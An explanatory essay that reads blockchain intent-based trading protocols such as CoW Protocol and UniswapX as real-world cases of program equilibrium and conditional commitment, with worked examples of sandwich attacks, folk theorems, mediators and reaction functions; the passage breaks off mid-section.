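# Conditional Orders and Intent Protocols as Real Deployments of Program Equilibrium

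## Blockchain trades, intents and the problem they solve

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no single operator. Some blockchains, most famously Ethereum, also run programs, and people use them to hold and exchange tokens, which can represent currencies, claims on dollars or stakes in projects. In intent-based trading, one way to exchange tokens, a trader signs a message stating what they will give up and the least they will accept in return. Specialists compete to fill the order, and a program on the blockchain moves the assets only if the result meets the signed terms. Intent-based systems such as CoW Protocol and UniswapX handle billions of dollars a month.

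In game theory, the signed message is a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act in a certain way if and only if a stated condition holds. The best-known results about such commitments concern games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action for its player. This makes cooperation possible in games where self-interest would otherwise rule it out. A set of such programs is a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different one.

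### Two strangers and a swap

Ana holds a token that Ben wants, and Ben holds one that Ana wants. Each values their own token at 1 and the other's at 3. If both deliver, each ends up with 3. If neither does, each stays at 1. If Ana delivers and Ben keeps his token, Ben has both, worth 4 to him, and Ana has nothing.

| Payoffs (Ana, Ben) | Ben delivers | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ana delivers | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
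| Ana keeps | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ana gets 1 more by keeping her token whatever Ben does (4 instead of 3 if he hands his over, 1 instead of 0 if he keeps it). The same is true for Ben, so both keep their tokens and get 1, although each would get 3 if they traded. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which courts, reputation and the hope of further business usually resolve in ordinary commerce. They help much less on a blockchain, where traders may be known only by an address they can abandon at any time.

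What a blockchain offers instead is the smart contract, a program on the ledger that every computer in the network runs in the same way and that can move assets by fixed rules. Ana and Ben can use one to make their swap atomic, which means that both transfers happen or both fail. The two outcomes in which one of them ends up with everything then disappear. If both sign, each gets 3; otherwise each stays at 1. Signing costs Ana nothing if Ben stays away and gains her 2 if he signs as well. (Both staying away is still an equilibrium, since one signature alone changes nothing, but neither has a reason to prefer it.)

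The atomic swap solves the problem of who has to deliver first. Ana must still find Ben and agree on a rate with him, in a market where other people can watch her.

### The public queue and the sandwich attack

Most traders on Ethereum trade with a pool instead of looking for someone like Ben. A pool is a smart contract that holds two tokens and sets its price from its own balances. The trader sends a transaction, which is a signed instruction that names the contract to run and its inputs. The transaction typically waits in a public queue, the mempool, until a block builder picks it up. Block builders assemble transactions into blocks and so decide their order. The profit that someone can make by choosing, inserting or ordering transactions in a block is usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

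The standard example is the sandwich attack, in which an attacker buys just before the victim's trade, in the same direction, and sells just after it (Canidio and Henneke, 2024, *Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents*). Suppose a pool holds 1,000 units each of tokens A and B, keeps the product of the two balances constant and charges no fee. A trader submits a transaction to pay in 100 B, which would normally buy 90.9 A, but the transaction accepts as little as 75 A. An attacker who sees it in the queue pays in 100 B first and receives the 90.9 A, so the trader's 100 B now buys only 75.8 A. The attacker then sells the 90.9 A back to the pool for 118 B, a profit of 18 B. Real traders set much tighter limits, but the attack works the same way.

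The trader did set a limit price, the worst exchange rate that an order permits, and the pool respected it. The limit capped the loss, but the attacker could also use it to work out how far to push the price. *New trends in decentralized exchange applications; exploring the design space*, an article on the forum of the MEV research organisation Flashbots, says that orders in the public queue will probably execute at the worst price they allow.

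Some MEV costs the trader nothing. Suppose nobody attacks, and the trader's 100 B has just pushed up the price of A in the pool. Someone who can buy 90.9 A elsewhere at the old price of 1 B each can sell them to the pool for 100 B and keep 9.1 B, while the first trader still has 90.9 A. The second trade is a backrun, a trade placed directly after another to profit from the price change it caused.

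*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem in terms closer to game theory. A transaction is a small program that makes a decision on a trader's behalf, and the party that orders transactions mediates between these programs. It can simulate them as often as it likes before committing to anything itself. In theory, the ability to simulate other players encourages cooperation, but when only one party has it, that party can also use it to take most of the gains.

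### From transactions to intents

An intent is a signed message that specifies which results its author will accept, but not how to reach them. At a 2023 workshop summarised in Anoma's *Intents Aren't Real*, John Adler of the blockchain project Celestia said that transactions typically constrain the inputs of a computation, while intents constrain its outputs. The trader in the sandwich example specified a pool and a payment of 100 B. With an intent, the trader would have offered 100 B for at least a certain amount of A, from any source.

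*New trends* gives a minimal example. A user signs an order to swap 5,000 A for B at a rate of at least two B for one A. A second user accepts the order, and the contract transfers 5,000 A to the second user and 10,000 B to the first. This is the same trade as Ana and Ben's, except that Ana has signed an offer open to anyone who meets her terms, so she doesn't have to find Ben first.

Usually the second party is a professional. Canidio and Henneke compare an intent to the instruction that a client gives a stockbroker, who splits it into smaller orders and sends them to particular markets. The broker normally has the client's order to itself, whereas an intent is auctioned among specialists called solvers (fillers on UniswapX), who compete to execute it. A solver may sell from its own stock, trade with public pools, or match traders who want opposite trades. Canidio and Henneke put the usual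 number of bidders at 10 to 25, and *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges* (Zhang, 2026) found about 22 active solvers on CoW Protocol.

The winning solver sends a transaction to the settlement contract, the program that checks the signed orders and moves the assets only if their terms are met. A block builder then places that transaction in a block like any other, so a sandwich attack is still possible. Canidio and Henneke note that solvers face this attack themselves and use sophisticated strategies against it, which means the danger has moved, at least in part, to someone better equipped to handle it. Other participants, called searchers, are traders who look for profit in the order of other people's transactions. The roles overlap in practice, and one speaker at the 2023 workshop even classed searchers as solvers.

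Three systems matter most for the comparison with theory. CoW Protocol is named after the "coincidence of wants", which occurs when two traders each want what the other is selling. It groups orders into batches and lets solvers bid to execute them. In 2025 it began switching from a format with one winning solver per batch to one that allows several.

UniswapX comes from the developers of Uniswap, the largest decentralised exchange. It auctions each order separately. The price starts in the trader's favour and falls until a filler accepts it.

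Flashbots' MEV-Share serves users who send ordinary transactions rather than open-ended orders. The user reveals part of a pending transaction, searchers bid for the right to backrun it, and the user receives a share of the proceeds.

### How much money is involved

On Ethereum alone, CoW Protocol handled $11.2 billion in September 2025, 1inch Fusion (a competitor that also uses falling-price auctions) $1.8 billion and UniswapX $650 million, according to Canidio and Henneke. Decentralised exchanges on all blockchains handled nearly $500 billion that month, according to figures in The Block's *DEX volume hits all-time high in October as traders reposition funds* (2025). The three protocols' total of about $13.7 billion suggests that intents were perhaps 3% of the market. The comparison is loose because solvers fill many intents through those same exchanges, so some of the money is counted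 twice.

CoW DAO, the organisation that governs CoW Protocol, reported $87 billion in trading volume for 2025, more than double the $40.2 billion of 2024. Trading was much slower the following spring. For April 2026 CoW DAO (2026) reported $4.0 billion across 292,947 trades, an average of nearly $14,000 each, with all but $0.2 billion of the total on Ethereum. In May the volume was $2.2 billion, about a fifth of the previous September's. The protocol still ranked second among aggregators, the services that search many exchanges for the best price. CoW DAO put its share of aggregator volume at 16.8%, behind 0x at 18.7% and ahead of 1inch Fusion at 14.2%. NewsBTC's *CoW Swap Adds Native Solana Trading With Solver Auctions* (2026) reported that an early version opened in November 2026 on Solana, another large blockchain, with a network of more than 30 solvers.

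By May 2026 the protocol had processed about $201 billion, and CoW DAO (2026) counted $1.21 billion of surplus returned to users, or 0.6% of that volume. Surplus is what a trader receives beyond the limit price, so the figure depends on where traders set their limits and does not measure how much better they did than they would have elsewhere.

### What the builders took from game theory

The link between these systems and the theory of conditional commitment is partly documented. In August 2023 Christopher Goes of Heliax, the company that develops the intent-based blockchain architecture Anoma, gave a short history of intents at the workshop that Anoma summarised. The history starts in 2009 and earlier, with the literature on program equilibrium and *A commitment folk theorem*, a paper proving that conditional commitments can support essentially any outcome that leaves each player at least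 as well off as they could make themselves alone. The blockchain entries begin in 2018 with Wyvern, a protocol that matched a buyer's intent with a seller's so that asset and payment changed hands atomically. In 2019 Virgil Griffith argued that Ethereum could turn non-cooperative games into cooperative ones, and in 2022 Anoma's white paper described an intent as a signed message, kept off the blockchain, that encodes the changes its author wants. According to Anoma's *TL;DW*, Goes had worked on Wyvern, which the marketplace OpenSea later adopted.

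In the talk *Realizing intents with a resource model*, Goes (2023) starts from program equilibrium and asks what would happen if people sent commitments to a blockchain and let it compute the equilibrium. Goes lists four obstacles to doing this, then proposes a different design in which the prisoner's dilemma and a token swap are two instances of the same pattern. Anoma's *Intents Newsletter* later called program equilibrium "the closest recent research basis for intents".

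All of this comes from people around one project, Anoma, and Goes traced the lineage after the fact. It is good evidence of what Anoma's designers had read, but weak evidence about CoW Protocol or UniswapX. Canidio and Henneke, who both work at CoW Protocol, relate its auction mainly to the academic literature on combinatorial auctions and cooperative game theory.

Researchers at Flashbots came to study commitment through their work on MEV. Sun's *MEV and Credible Commitment Devices* imagines that Kim owns a box that carries out whatever actions he delegates to it, and that everyone knows this. The box lets Kim and his "frienemy" Don escape the prisoner's dilemma. But if only Kim can use it, he will commit to terms that give him 3 and Don 1, which is no more than Don would get without it. If both can use it, either of them may end up with the 3. The box represents a blockchain, a commitment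 device that anyone may use, and MEV is what people can extort from one another with it. Sun concludes that if coalitions cost nothing to form, MEV equals the entire gain from coordination, and the box is useless. Flashbots presented a milder version in a recorded discussion between Sun and Barnabé Monnot of the Ethereum Foundation, which held that credible commitments are a major part of what blockchains are good for and that MEV necessarily follows from them.

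The useless box is a limiting case, and forming a coalition does take resources. Still, the argument shows that a commitment device can make cooperation possible without determining who gets the gains, a distinction that the swap between Ana and Ben doesn't make clear. Sun and colleagues make a related argument about artificial agents. Much research on cooperation between AI systems assumes that agents can commit credibly. On blockchains, programs already do so against opponents with a great deal of money at stake, so Sun and colleagues propose using blockchains as a testing ground.

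A program equilibrium requires more than commitment. Each program reads the others, and everyone cooperates because each program threatens to defect against a different one. Ana gets her 3 even though her order reads neither Ben's reasoning nor his order. Her order specifies a result, and the settlement contract cancels everything if that result does not come about. Do these systems realise program equilibrium, or do they do something weaker that works for other reasons?

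## The theory of conditional commitment

In the program game built on Ana and Ben's swap, each submits a program that reads the other program's text and then decides whether to deliver. The payoffs are the same as in the original swap. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither Ana nor Ben would gain by changing only their own program.

The idea appeared several times before Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it a name and a general theory. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to papers by Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Howard's work included a short BASIC program that prints "Same Program" when its input is its own text and "Different Program" otherwise, according to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011). McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all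 rely on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

### Cooperating with a copy

Suppose Ana and Ben both submit this program: if the other program's text is the same as mine, deliver; otherwise keep. The texts match, so both deliver and each gets 3. To check whether this is an equilibrium, we hold Ana's program fixed and let Ben try something else.

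| Ben submits | Ana's program | Ben's program | Payoffs (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text | delivers | delivers | 3, 3 |
| "Always keep" | keeps | keeps | 1, 1 |
| "Always deliver" | keeps | delivers | 4, 0 |
| The same rule with an extra space | keeps | keeps | 1, 1 |

The table covers only three deviations, but the rest are no better. Any different text makes Ana's program keep, and from then on Ben gets 1 if his program keeps, 0 if it delivers and something in between if it randomises. He can't reach 3. The same holds for Ana, so the pair is a program equilibrium. (Tennenholtz avoids programs that run forever by using a language without loops.)

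The game is still played only once. In a repeated game, Ana could punish Ben in a later round, but here her program contains the punishment and applies it in the same round. This works only if the programs are final. If Ben could switch to "always keep" after Ana's program had read his original one, he would get 4.

### The folk theorems

The old outcome, in which neither player cooperates and each gets 1, is also an equilibrium, because if both submit "always keep", neither can gain by changing programs. Tennenholtz proved that program games generally have many equilibria, and that the payoffs they can produce are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational.

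Payoffs are feasible if the players can get them, on average, by some choice of strategies, where each player may randomise independently. They are individually rational if every player gets at least their threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. Ana's threat point is 1, because the worst Ben can do to her is keep his token, and she then keeps hers.

The proof extends the program that cooperates with copies of itself. Every player submits the same program, which lists a strategy for each player to follow and, for each player, the strategies the others would use to hold that player to the threat point. If all the programs match, they play the first set of strategies. If exactly one player's program differs, the others punish that player, who therefore can't gain by deviating.

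Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games. This one allows very unequal bargains. Suppose Ana's program always delivers and Ben's delivers with probability 1/3. On average, Ana then gets 1 and Ben gets 3.67, so Ana does no better than if they had never traded. Both payoffs are still at or above the players' threat points, so a pair of matching programs can sustain this outcome just as well as the even split.

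*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, the working paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues that became *A commitment folk theorem*, extends the result for two players. It replaces programs with commitment devices. A commitment device can be anything that selects an action for its owner in response to the other player's device, such as a lawyer with fixed instructions or a newspaper advertisement that promises to match a competitor's price.

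The extension matters in games where the players do best by taking turns. In one of the paper's examples, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both enter, each gets 1, and if neither enters, each gets 0. Ideally, the firms would toss a coin to decide which one enters, for an average of 5 each. Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently, so sometimes both firms enter and sometimes neither does. If both firms enter with the same probability, the best probability is 5/9, which gives each firm about 2.78 on average.

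Kalai and colleagues have the devices run the lottery jointly. Each device contains a description of the agreed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. As long as one player picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. If the descriptions differ, both devices play their fallback actions, which serve as the punishment. Commitment is voluntary, since a player may also decline to commit and play the original game.

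The theorems establish which outcomes commitments can hold in place, but not how strangers would arrive at any particular one. Ana and Ben must somehow settle on the same text, or the same lottery, before they submit anything, and they have opposed interests in which one it is. Kalai and colleagues concede that their construction needs "substantial coordination" to achieve anything better than the punishment payoffs. The theorems also assume that the players know the whole game, including what each outcome is worth to everyone else. (The device space in the Kalai paper can be built without that knowledge, but a player still needs it to choose well.)

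*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on selection. It simulates populations of programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which the more successful programs become more common. More cooperation emerged when the programs could learn more about each other. This is encouraging for the prisoner's dilemma, where one cooperative outcome stands out, but it doesn't show how Ana and Ben should divide the gains when many divisions are stable.

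### Why comparing texts is fragile

The last row of the table above shows the practical weakness of the original program. Ben wants to cooperate and has written the same rule, but a stray space prevents the deal. Two programs in different languages would fail the same way. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Daniel Filan (2026), Oesterheld points out that people can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but this becomes very difficult when they write complicated programs independently and at different times.

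Van der Hoek and colleagues remove the need for identical program texts by letting each player's conditions refer to what the other players do. Because no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave identically, they restrict players to simple decision trees and use an established technique for checking the behaviour of such systems. But the conditions can now refer to each other in a circle, and even finding out whether a consistent outcome exists is NP-complete, which means it can be very slow in the worst case.

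Two other repairs have received more attention. One has programs run each other, and the other has them search for proofs about each other.

### Programs that simulate each other

Suppose Ana's program simulates Ben's to see what it would do against hers, then copies that action. If Ben's program does the same, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program deliver immediately with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its action.

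With ε at 0.1, a chain of simulations between two such programs has a one in ten chance of stopping at each step, so it lasts ten steps on average. When it stops, the last program in the chain delivers. The program simulating it copies this and delivers too, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore deliver with certainty, although each program delivers unconditionally only a tenth of the time. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

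Ben could try to exploit the small chance that Ana's program delivers without looking. Let q be the probability that his program delivers. Hers then delivers with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and some algebra puts his average payoff at

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

When ε is below 2/3, Ben's expected payoff rises with q, so he does best by always delivering, which gives him 3. When ε is 0.1, for example, always keeping would give him 1.3. At 2/3 he is indifferent, and above that he prefers to keep, because Ana's program delivers so often without checking.

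With three or more players, the method can run forever. A program that simulates two others starts two simulations, each of which may start two more, and for small ε the number can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) fix this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines the number of rounds of simulation, and each simulated program receives a shortened version of it, so all the programs reach the last round together. The programs can then support any outcome that gives every player more than their threat point.

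Without them, some of these outcomes cannot be achieved. In one example, three pirates can share 30 gold pieces equally. If one tries to run off with more, the other two must hire a lawyer at the same time to stop that pirate. A pirate whose program defects only some of the time can profit, because the other two programs may detect this only in separate, independent simulations and often fail to punish together.

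### Programs that search for proofs

A program can also try to prove what the other will do. Ana's program could search every proof up to some maximum length, deliver if it finds a proof that Ben's program will deliver to it, and keep otherwise. This approach goes back to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014), whose version put no limit on proof length and so could not run on a real computer. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016, preprint of a 2019 article) showed that the approach also works with a limit.

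When two such programs meet, both find a proof and deliver if the search limit is large enough. This is surprising because each delivers only if it can first prove that the other will, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them initially got it wrong.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why both programs deliver. For any statement P, if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs deliver. If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and, by their own rules, deliver, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this from the text of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which the last step needs when the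 programs stop searching at some point.

Nobody can exploit a program of this kind. It delivers only when it has a proof that the other program will deliver, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. Ben therefore can't get 4. The most he can get is 3, by submitting a program that can be proved to deliver. Duclaux and colleagues have since written the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

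Proofs about complicated programs can be hard to find. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, whereas simulating one only requires running it.

The two repairs are compatible. Oesterheld showed that a program that simulates and a program that searches for proofs cooperate when they meet, as do several variants of the proof-searching program. The original text-comparing program cooperates with none of them. This is good evidence that the newer programs are less sensitive to how the other player goes about cooperating, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. But nobody has yet turned this robustness into a formal requirement, and Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who saw the work at a conference found the omission strange.

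### Mediators

Ana and Ben could avoid reading each other's programs by handing the decision to a third party. In game theory, a mediator is a reliable party or device that acts for the players who authorise it, by a rule known in advance. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006), who introduced the idea, stress that a mediator can't force anyone to take part. A player who doesn't authorise it acts alone. The rule may depend on who has authorised the mediator, and this is enough to solve the prisoner's dilemma.

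Suppose the mediator delivers both players' tokens if both authorise it, and if only one does, keeps that player's token. If Ben has authorised it, Ana gets 3 by doing the same, 1 by keeping her token and 0 by delivering it. If Ben has not and Ana does, the mediator keeps her token, which is what she would have chosen anyway. So whatever Ben does, authorising the mediator is at least as good for Ana as any alternative, but with the text-comparing program she has to guess which text he will submit.

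A mediated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game, in which each player can either authorise the mediator or choose an action directly. Monderer and Tennenholtz focus on the stricter strong mediated equilibrium, in which no group of players can deviate together so that all of its members gain. The example also meets this condition, since Ana and Ben cannot both get more than 3. The condition is hard to meet with more players, but Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that mediators can meet it in a wide range of games.

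How much a mediator can do depends on the information it has. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare how well mediators with different information can bring about outcomes that are stable even when groups of players deviate together. A mediator's rule can also be learned instead of written by a person. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside the agents it served, aiming to raise their total payoff while keeping it worthwhile for them to use the mediator.

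A published rule also gives the players something to coordinate on, which the folk theorems don't provide. The bargaining problem remains, however, and whoever writes the rule largely decides who gets the gains. A mediator that always delivered on Ana's behalf but delivered on Ben's only 40% of the time would leave her with 1.2 and him with 3.6. If this were the only mediator available, Ana would still do better by authorising it when Ben had.

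### Reaction functions

The simplest conditional promise Ana could make, "I will deliver if Ben does", depends on Ben's action rather than his program. Promises like this can be incompatible, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate with two shops that each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues solve this by letting commitments respond only to other commitments. If each shop posts a price of $500 and promises to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

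Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, retain the simple promises and deal with the circularity directly. Each player commits to a reaction function, which fixes that player's action for every combination of the other players' actions. An outcome can occur only if it is a fixed point, meaning that each player's action is the one their reaction function prescribes given the others' actions. With two players and two actions each, a player has only four possible reaction functions, compared with an unlimited number of programs.

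Suppose Ana commits to match whatever Ben does.

| Ben's reaction function | Fixed points | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Match Ana | Both deliver, or both keep | 3 or 1 |
| Always deliver | Both deliver | 3 |
| Always keep | Both keep | 1 |
| Do the opposite of Ana | None | No outcome |

The first row of the table has two fixed points and the last has none, so both need a further rule. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of reaction functions by the fixed point they like best, and that any fixed point is better than none. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another reaction function, and one of the fixed points is at least as good as the others for everybody. When both players match, both prefer the fixed point in which they deliver, and the table shows that Ben can't get more than 3 by switching. Matching is therefore an equilibrium. It is also the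 only pair of reaction functions that supports cooperation, because if Ana promised to deliver even when Ben kept, he would keep.

The requirement that everyone prefer the same fixed point is harder to meet in the battle of the sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. If both choose x, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2; if both choose y, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1; if they go to different places, both get 0. When each promises to match the other, both x and y are fixed points, but the players disagree about which is better, so this pair of promises is not an equilibrium. There is one equilibrium in which both always go to x and another in which both always go to y.

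Promises can also lead to a bad equilibrium. If each player promises to go wherever the other does not, the only fixed points are the two in which they miss each other, and neither can gain by changing their promise alone. This is possible because, in two-player games, reaction functions can support any outcome that gives each player at least their maxmin payoff, which is the most a player can guarantee by choosing a single action without knowing what the other will do. In the battle of the sexes, that payoff is 0, since whichever place a player chooses, the other might go elsewhere.

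The result resembles Tennenholtz's folk theorem, but the threats can be harsher because a reaction function responds to the action itself. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Programs that randomise leave both players with an average of zero. With reaction functions, one player commits to a side and the other commits to the winning reply to either side, so the first player loses whichever side they choose.

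With at least four players, or at least three who each have three or more actions, every possible outcome has some set of reaction functions that supports it, even outcomes that are terrible for everybody. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove this by choosing the functions so that a player who deviates can't create a new fixed point. The deviation then leads either to the same outcome or to none, which the model ranks below everything else. They call the construction highly artificial. It also depends on that ranking, which might not hold in practice. A real contract that found no fixed point could return everyone's money, and a player facing a terrible outcome might well prefer that.

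Gudmundsson and Hougaard respond by focusing on safe reaction functions, which guarantee a player at least their maxmin payoff whatever the others do. Matching is safe in the prisoner's dilemma because Ana gets 3 if Ben delivers and 1 if he keeps, and 1 is the most she could guarantee herself. Not every game has an equilibrium in safe reaction functions, but when such equilibria exist, at least one has an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off.

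Gudmundsson and Hougaard also look for functions that people might use in practice, mainly in games about shared investments. Suppose three people can each invest between 0 and 10 in a project, and every unit invested pays 0.5 to each of them. Investing a unit costs the investor 1 and returns only 0.5, so in the ordinary game nobody invests, even though each would gain 5 if all three invested 10. Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each player commit to match the average of the others' investments, rounded down. If one of the three refuses to invest, the other two end up investing zero as well, and the free rider gets nothing.

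The direction of rounding matters. If the others round up, a player can invest 9 and get 5.5 instead of 5, because the average of 9 and 10 rounds up to 10 and the others stay there. If they round down, they drop to 9 or lower, and the player gets at most 4.5.

In practice, each player would deploy a smart contract containing their reaction function and a deposit, which caps their investment. A coordinating contract would collect the commitments and deposits, compute a fixed point, make the investments and return any remaining money. Gudmundsson and Hougaard expect the computation to be the main difficulty. It becomes easy when no player's promised investment falls as the others invest more. The contract can then start from any suitable guess and apply the functions repeatedly until the numbers stop changing.

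The starting guess can decide the outcome, though. In the example with three investors, a contract that starts with everyone at 10 stays at 10, and one that starts with everyone at 0 stays at 0. The model assumes that the players get the fixed point they all prefer, but someone still has to write a contract that finds it. When the players prefer different fixed points, as in the battle of the sexes, whoever chooses the procedure also decides which of them does better.

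### What a commitment can depend on

These models differ most clearly in what each commitment depends on: a fact about the world (such as the date or a market price), other players' actions, or other players' commitments.

| Model | What a player's commitment depends on | How the outcome comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Program that compares texts | The other commitment, word for word | Both programs run |
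| Program that simulates or searches for proofs | The other commitment, through the action it would produce | Both programs run |
| Commitment device (Kalai and colleagues) | The other commitment | The devices' responses to each other |
| Mediator | Who else has authorised the mediator | The mediator applies its rule |
| Reaction function | The other players' actions | Someone finds a fixed point |

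Programs that use simulation or proof fall between responding to actions and responding to commitments. They need access to the other program, but use it only to determine what that program would do. The mediator also responds to commitments, but it needs only a list of who has signed up, and no player has to read anybody's program.

Facts about the world don't appear in the table because the basic games contain none that could change. They are the easiest conditions to handle, since tomorrow's date doesn't depend on what Ana promises today, so no circularity can arise. Ana can also make an order depend on a market price as if it were such a fact, but in a small pool her own trade moves the price, and so does any trade made just before hers.

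## The signed order as a conditional commitment

An order on CoW Protocol consists of twelve fields and a signature. Suppose Ana wants to exchange 2,000 DAI (a token worth about a dollar) for WETH (a token that represents Ethereum's own currency), and one WETH costs about 2,000 DAI. Her order, using the fields listed in CoW Protocol's *GPv2Settlement*, could look like this.

| Field | Ana's order | Meaning |
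|---|---|---|
| Sell token, buy token | DAI, WETH | What she gives and what she wants |
| Sell amount | 2,000 | What she gives |
| Buy amount | 0.993 | The least she accepts |
| Kind | Sell | The sell amount is exact and the buy amount a minimum (in a buy order, the buy amount is exact and the sell amount a maximum) |
| Valid to | In 30 minutes | When the order expires |
| Partially fillable | No | The order is fill-or-kill, so a solver executes all of it or none |
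| Receiver | Ana's address | Who gets the WETH |
| Fee amount | 0 | A fee in the token she sells |
| App data | A hash | Extra information that the contract doesn't enforce |
| Balance locations (two fields) | Ana's wallet | Where the tokens come from and go to |

The order has no separate field for the limit price, which follows from the two amounts. Here, Ana will pay at most 2,014 DAI per WETH. She rarely calculates the minimum amount of WETH herself. According to CoW Protocol's documentation, the trading software requests a quote, subtracts transaction costs and fees, and then subtracts the slippage tolerance, a margin for price movements. If 0.998 WETH remain after costs and fees and the tolerance is 0.5%, the order's minimum is 0.993 WETH.

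The settlement contract enforces the number in a signed order, even if the trader meant a different amount. An example order in CoW Protocol's *Signing schemes* offers ten million DAI, and a comment in the code gives the minimum to be received as 10,000 COW, the protocol's own token. But the contract counts in a token's smallest units, and 10,000 of those is a hundred-trillionth of one COW, so anyone who signed the order would be offering $10 million for practically nothing.

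### What the signature binds Ana to

Ana's wallet condenses the order into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes, and signs it. The hash also covers the blockchain and the address of the settlement contract, so nobody can alter the order or use the signature on another chain. (If a chain later splits in two, the signature works on both halves.)

Before moving anything, the contract checks that the signature is Ana's, that the order hasn't expired, that nobody has filled it already, and that the price is at least as good as her limit. It accepts settlements only from solvers on an approved list. The DAI stays in Ana's wallet until the order settles. She has separately permitted a contract called the vault relayer to withdraw it, but solvers never get that permission.

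These checks have known gaps. CoW Protocol's *Core* warns that if both amounts are zero and the order allows partial fills, a solver could execute it repeatedly and take the fee each time. If an order comes from a smart contract whose code ignores the app data field, an attacker can submit a copy with different app data and divert part of the surplus to themselves as a "partner fee". The trader still receives the signed minimum, but the order does not protect the surplus.

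Ana is also less tightly bound than a player in a program game, where the programs must be final. She can change her mind at any time before settlement. She can cancel for free by sending a signed cancellation to CoW Protocol's server, which then stops offering the order to solvers. CoW Protocol notes that this means trusting the server, and according to the code comments in *cowprotocol 1.0.0-alpha.1*, a software library for the protocol, such a cancellation can't recall an order already on its way to settlement. She can also pay for a transaction that invalidates the order in the settlement contract, but it has to reach a block before the settlement does. Or she can spend the DAI, since CoW Protocol lets traders sign several orders against the same balance and fills them only while the money is there.

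Settlement is atomic, so none of this brings back the prisoner's dilemma. If Ana no longer has the DAI, the settlement fails and Ben keeps his WETH. He loses some time, and the solver may have to pay for the failed transaction.

### Two orders, two fixed points

If we ignore expiry, Ana's order is a reaction function that gives 2,000 DAI if she receives at least 0.993 WETH, and nothing otherwise. Suppose Ben has signed a fill-or-kill order to sell 1 WETH for at least 1,990 DAI. Each of them gives either the full amount or nothing, so there are four combinations.

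| Ana gives | Ben gives | Ana's order prescribes | Ben's order prescribes | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 DAI | 1 WETH | 2,000 DAI | 1 WETH | Yes |
| 2,000 DAI | Nothing | Nothing | 1 WETH | No |
| Nothing | 1 WETH | 2,000 DAI | Nothing | No |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

Trade and no trade are both fixed points, just as mutual cooperation and mutual defection are when two players promise to match each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that the players get the fixed point they both prefer. On CoW Protocol, no trade is the default, and the trade happens only if a solver finds that the orders are compatible and settles them. If Ben demanded 2,100 DAI, no trade would be the only fixed point.

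Neither order depends on the other's text or names the other trader. Differences in wording therefore can't prevent the deal, and Ana's order can be filled with WETH from any source.

Letting the amounts vary creates more fixed points. If Ben allows partial fills, he can satisfy both orders by giving Ana anything from 0.993 to 1 WETH for her 2,000 DAI. The range is worth about 14 DAI, and neither order determines how Ana and Ben split it.

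A fixed point is also not necessarily an equilibrium. If Ana knew Ben's limit, she could offer 1,990 DAI instead of 2,000 and still get his WETH. Whether traders profit from shading their orders like this depends on how the protocol divides the surplus.

### Goes's alternative to programs that read each other

In the 2023 talk, Goes starts with a function that takes the other player's commitment as input and returns an action. Goes finds four difficulties with this approach and ends up with commitments much like these orders.

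Two such functions may never finish, because each has to run the other. Goes's example avoids this as Oesterheld's program does, by cooperating 1% of the time without running the other function. But a chain of calls then lasts a hundred steps on average, and the result depends on a source of randomness that everyone must trust.

A function also has to determine what the other function will do. Checking whether their texts are equal is easy, but it can't express complicated preferences. For those, a commitment would have to check arbitrary properties of another party's code, which Goes considers possible but cumbersome.

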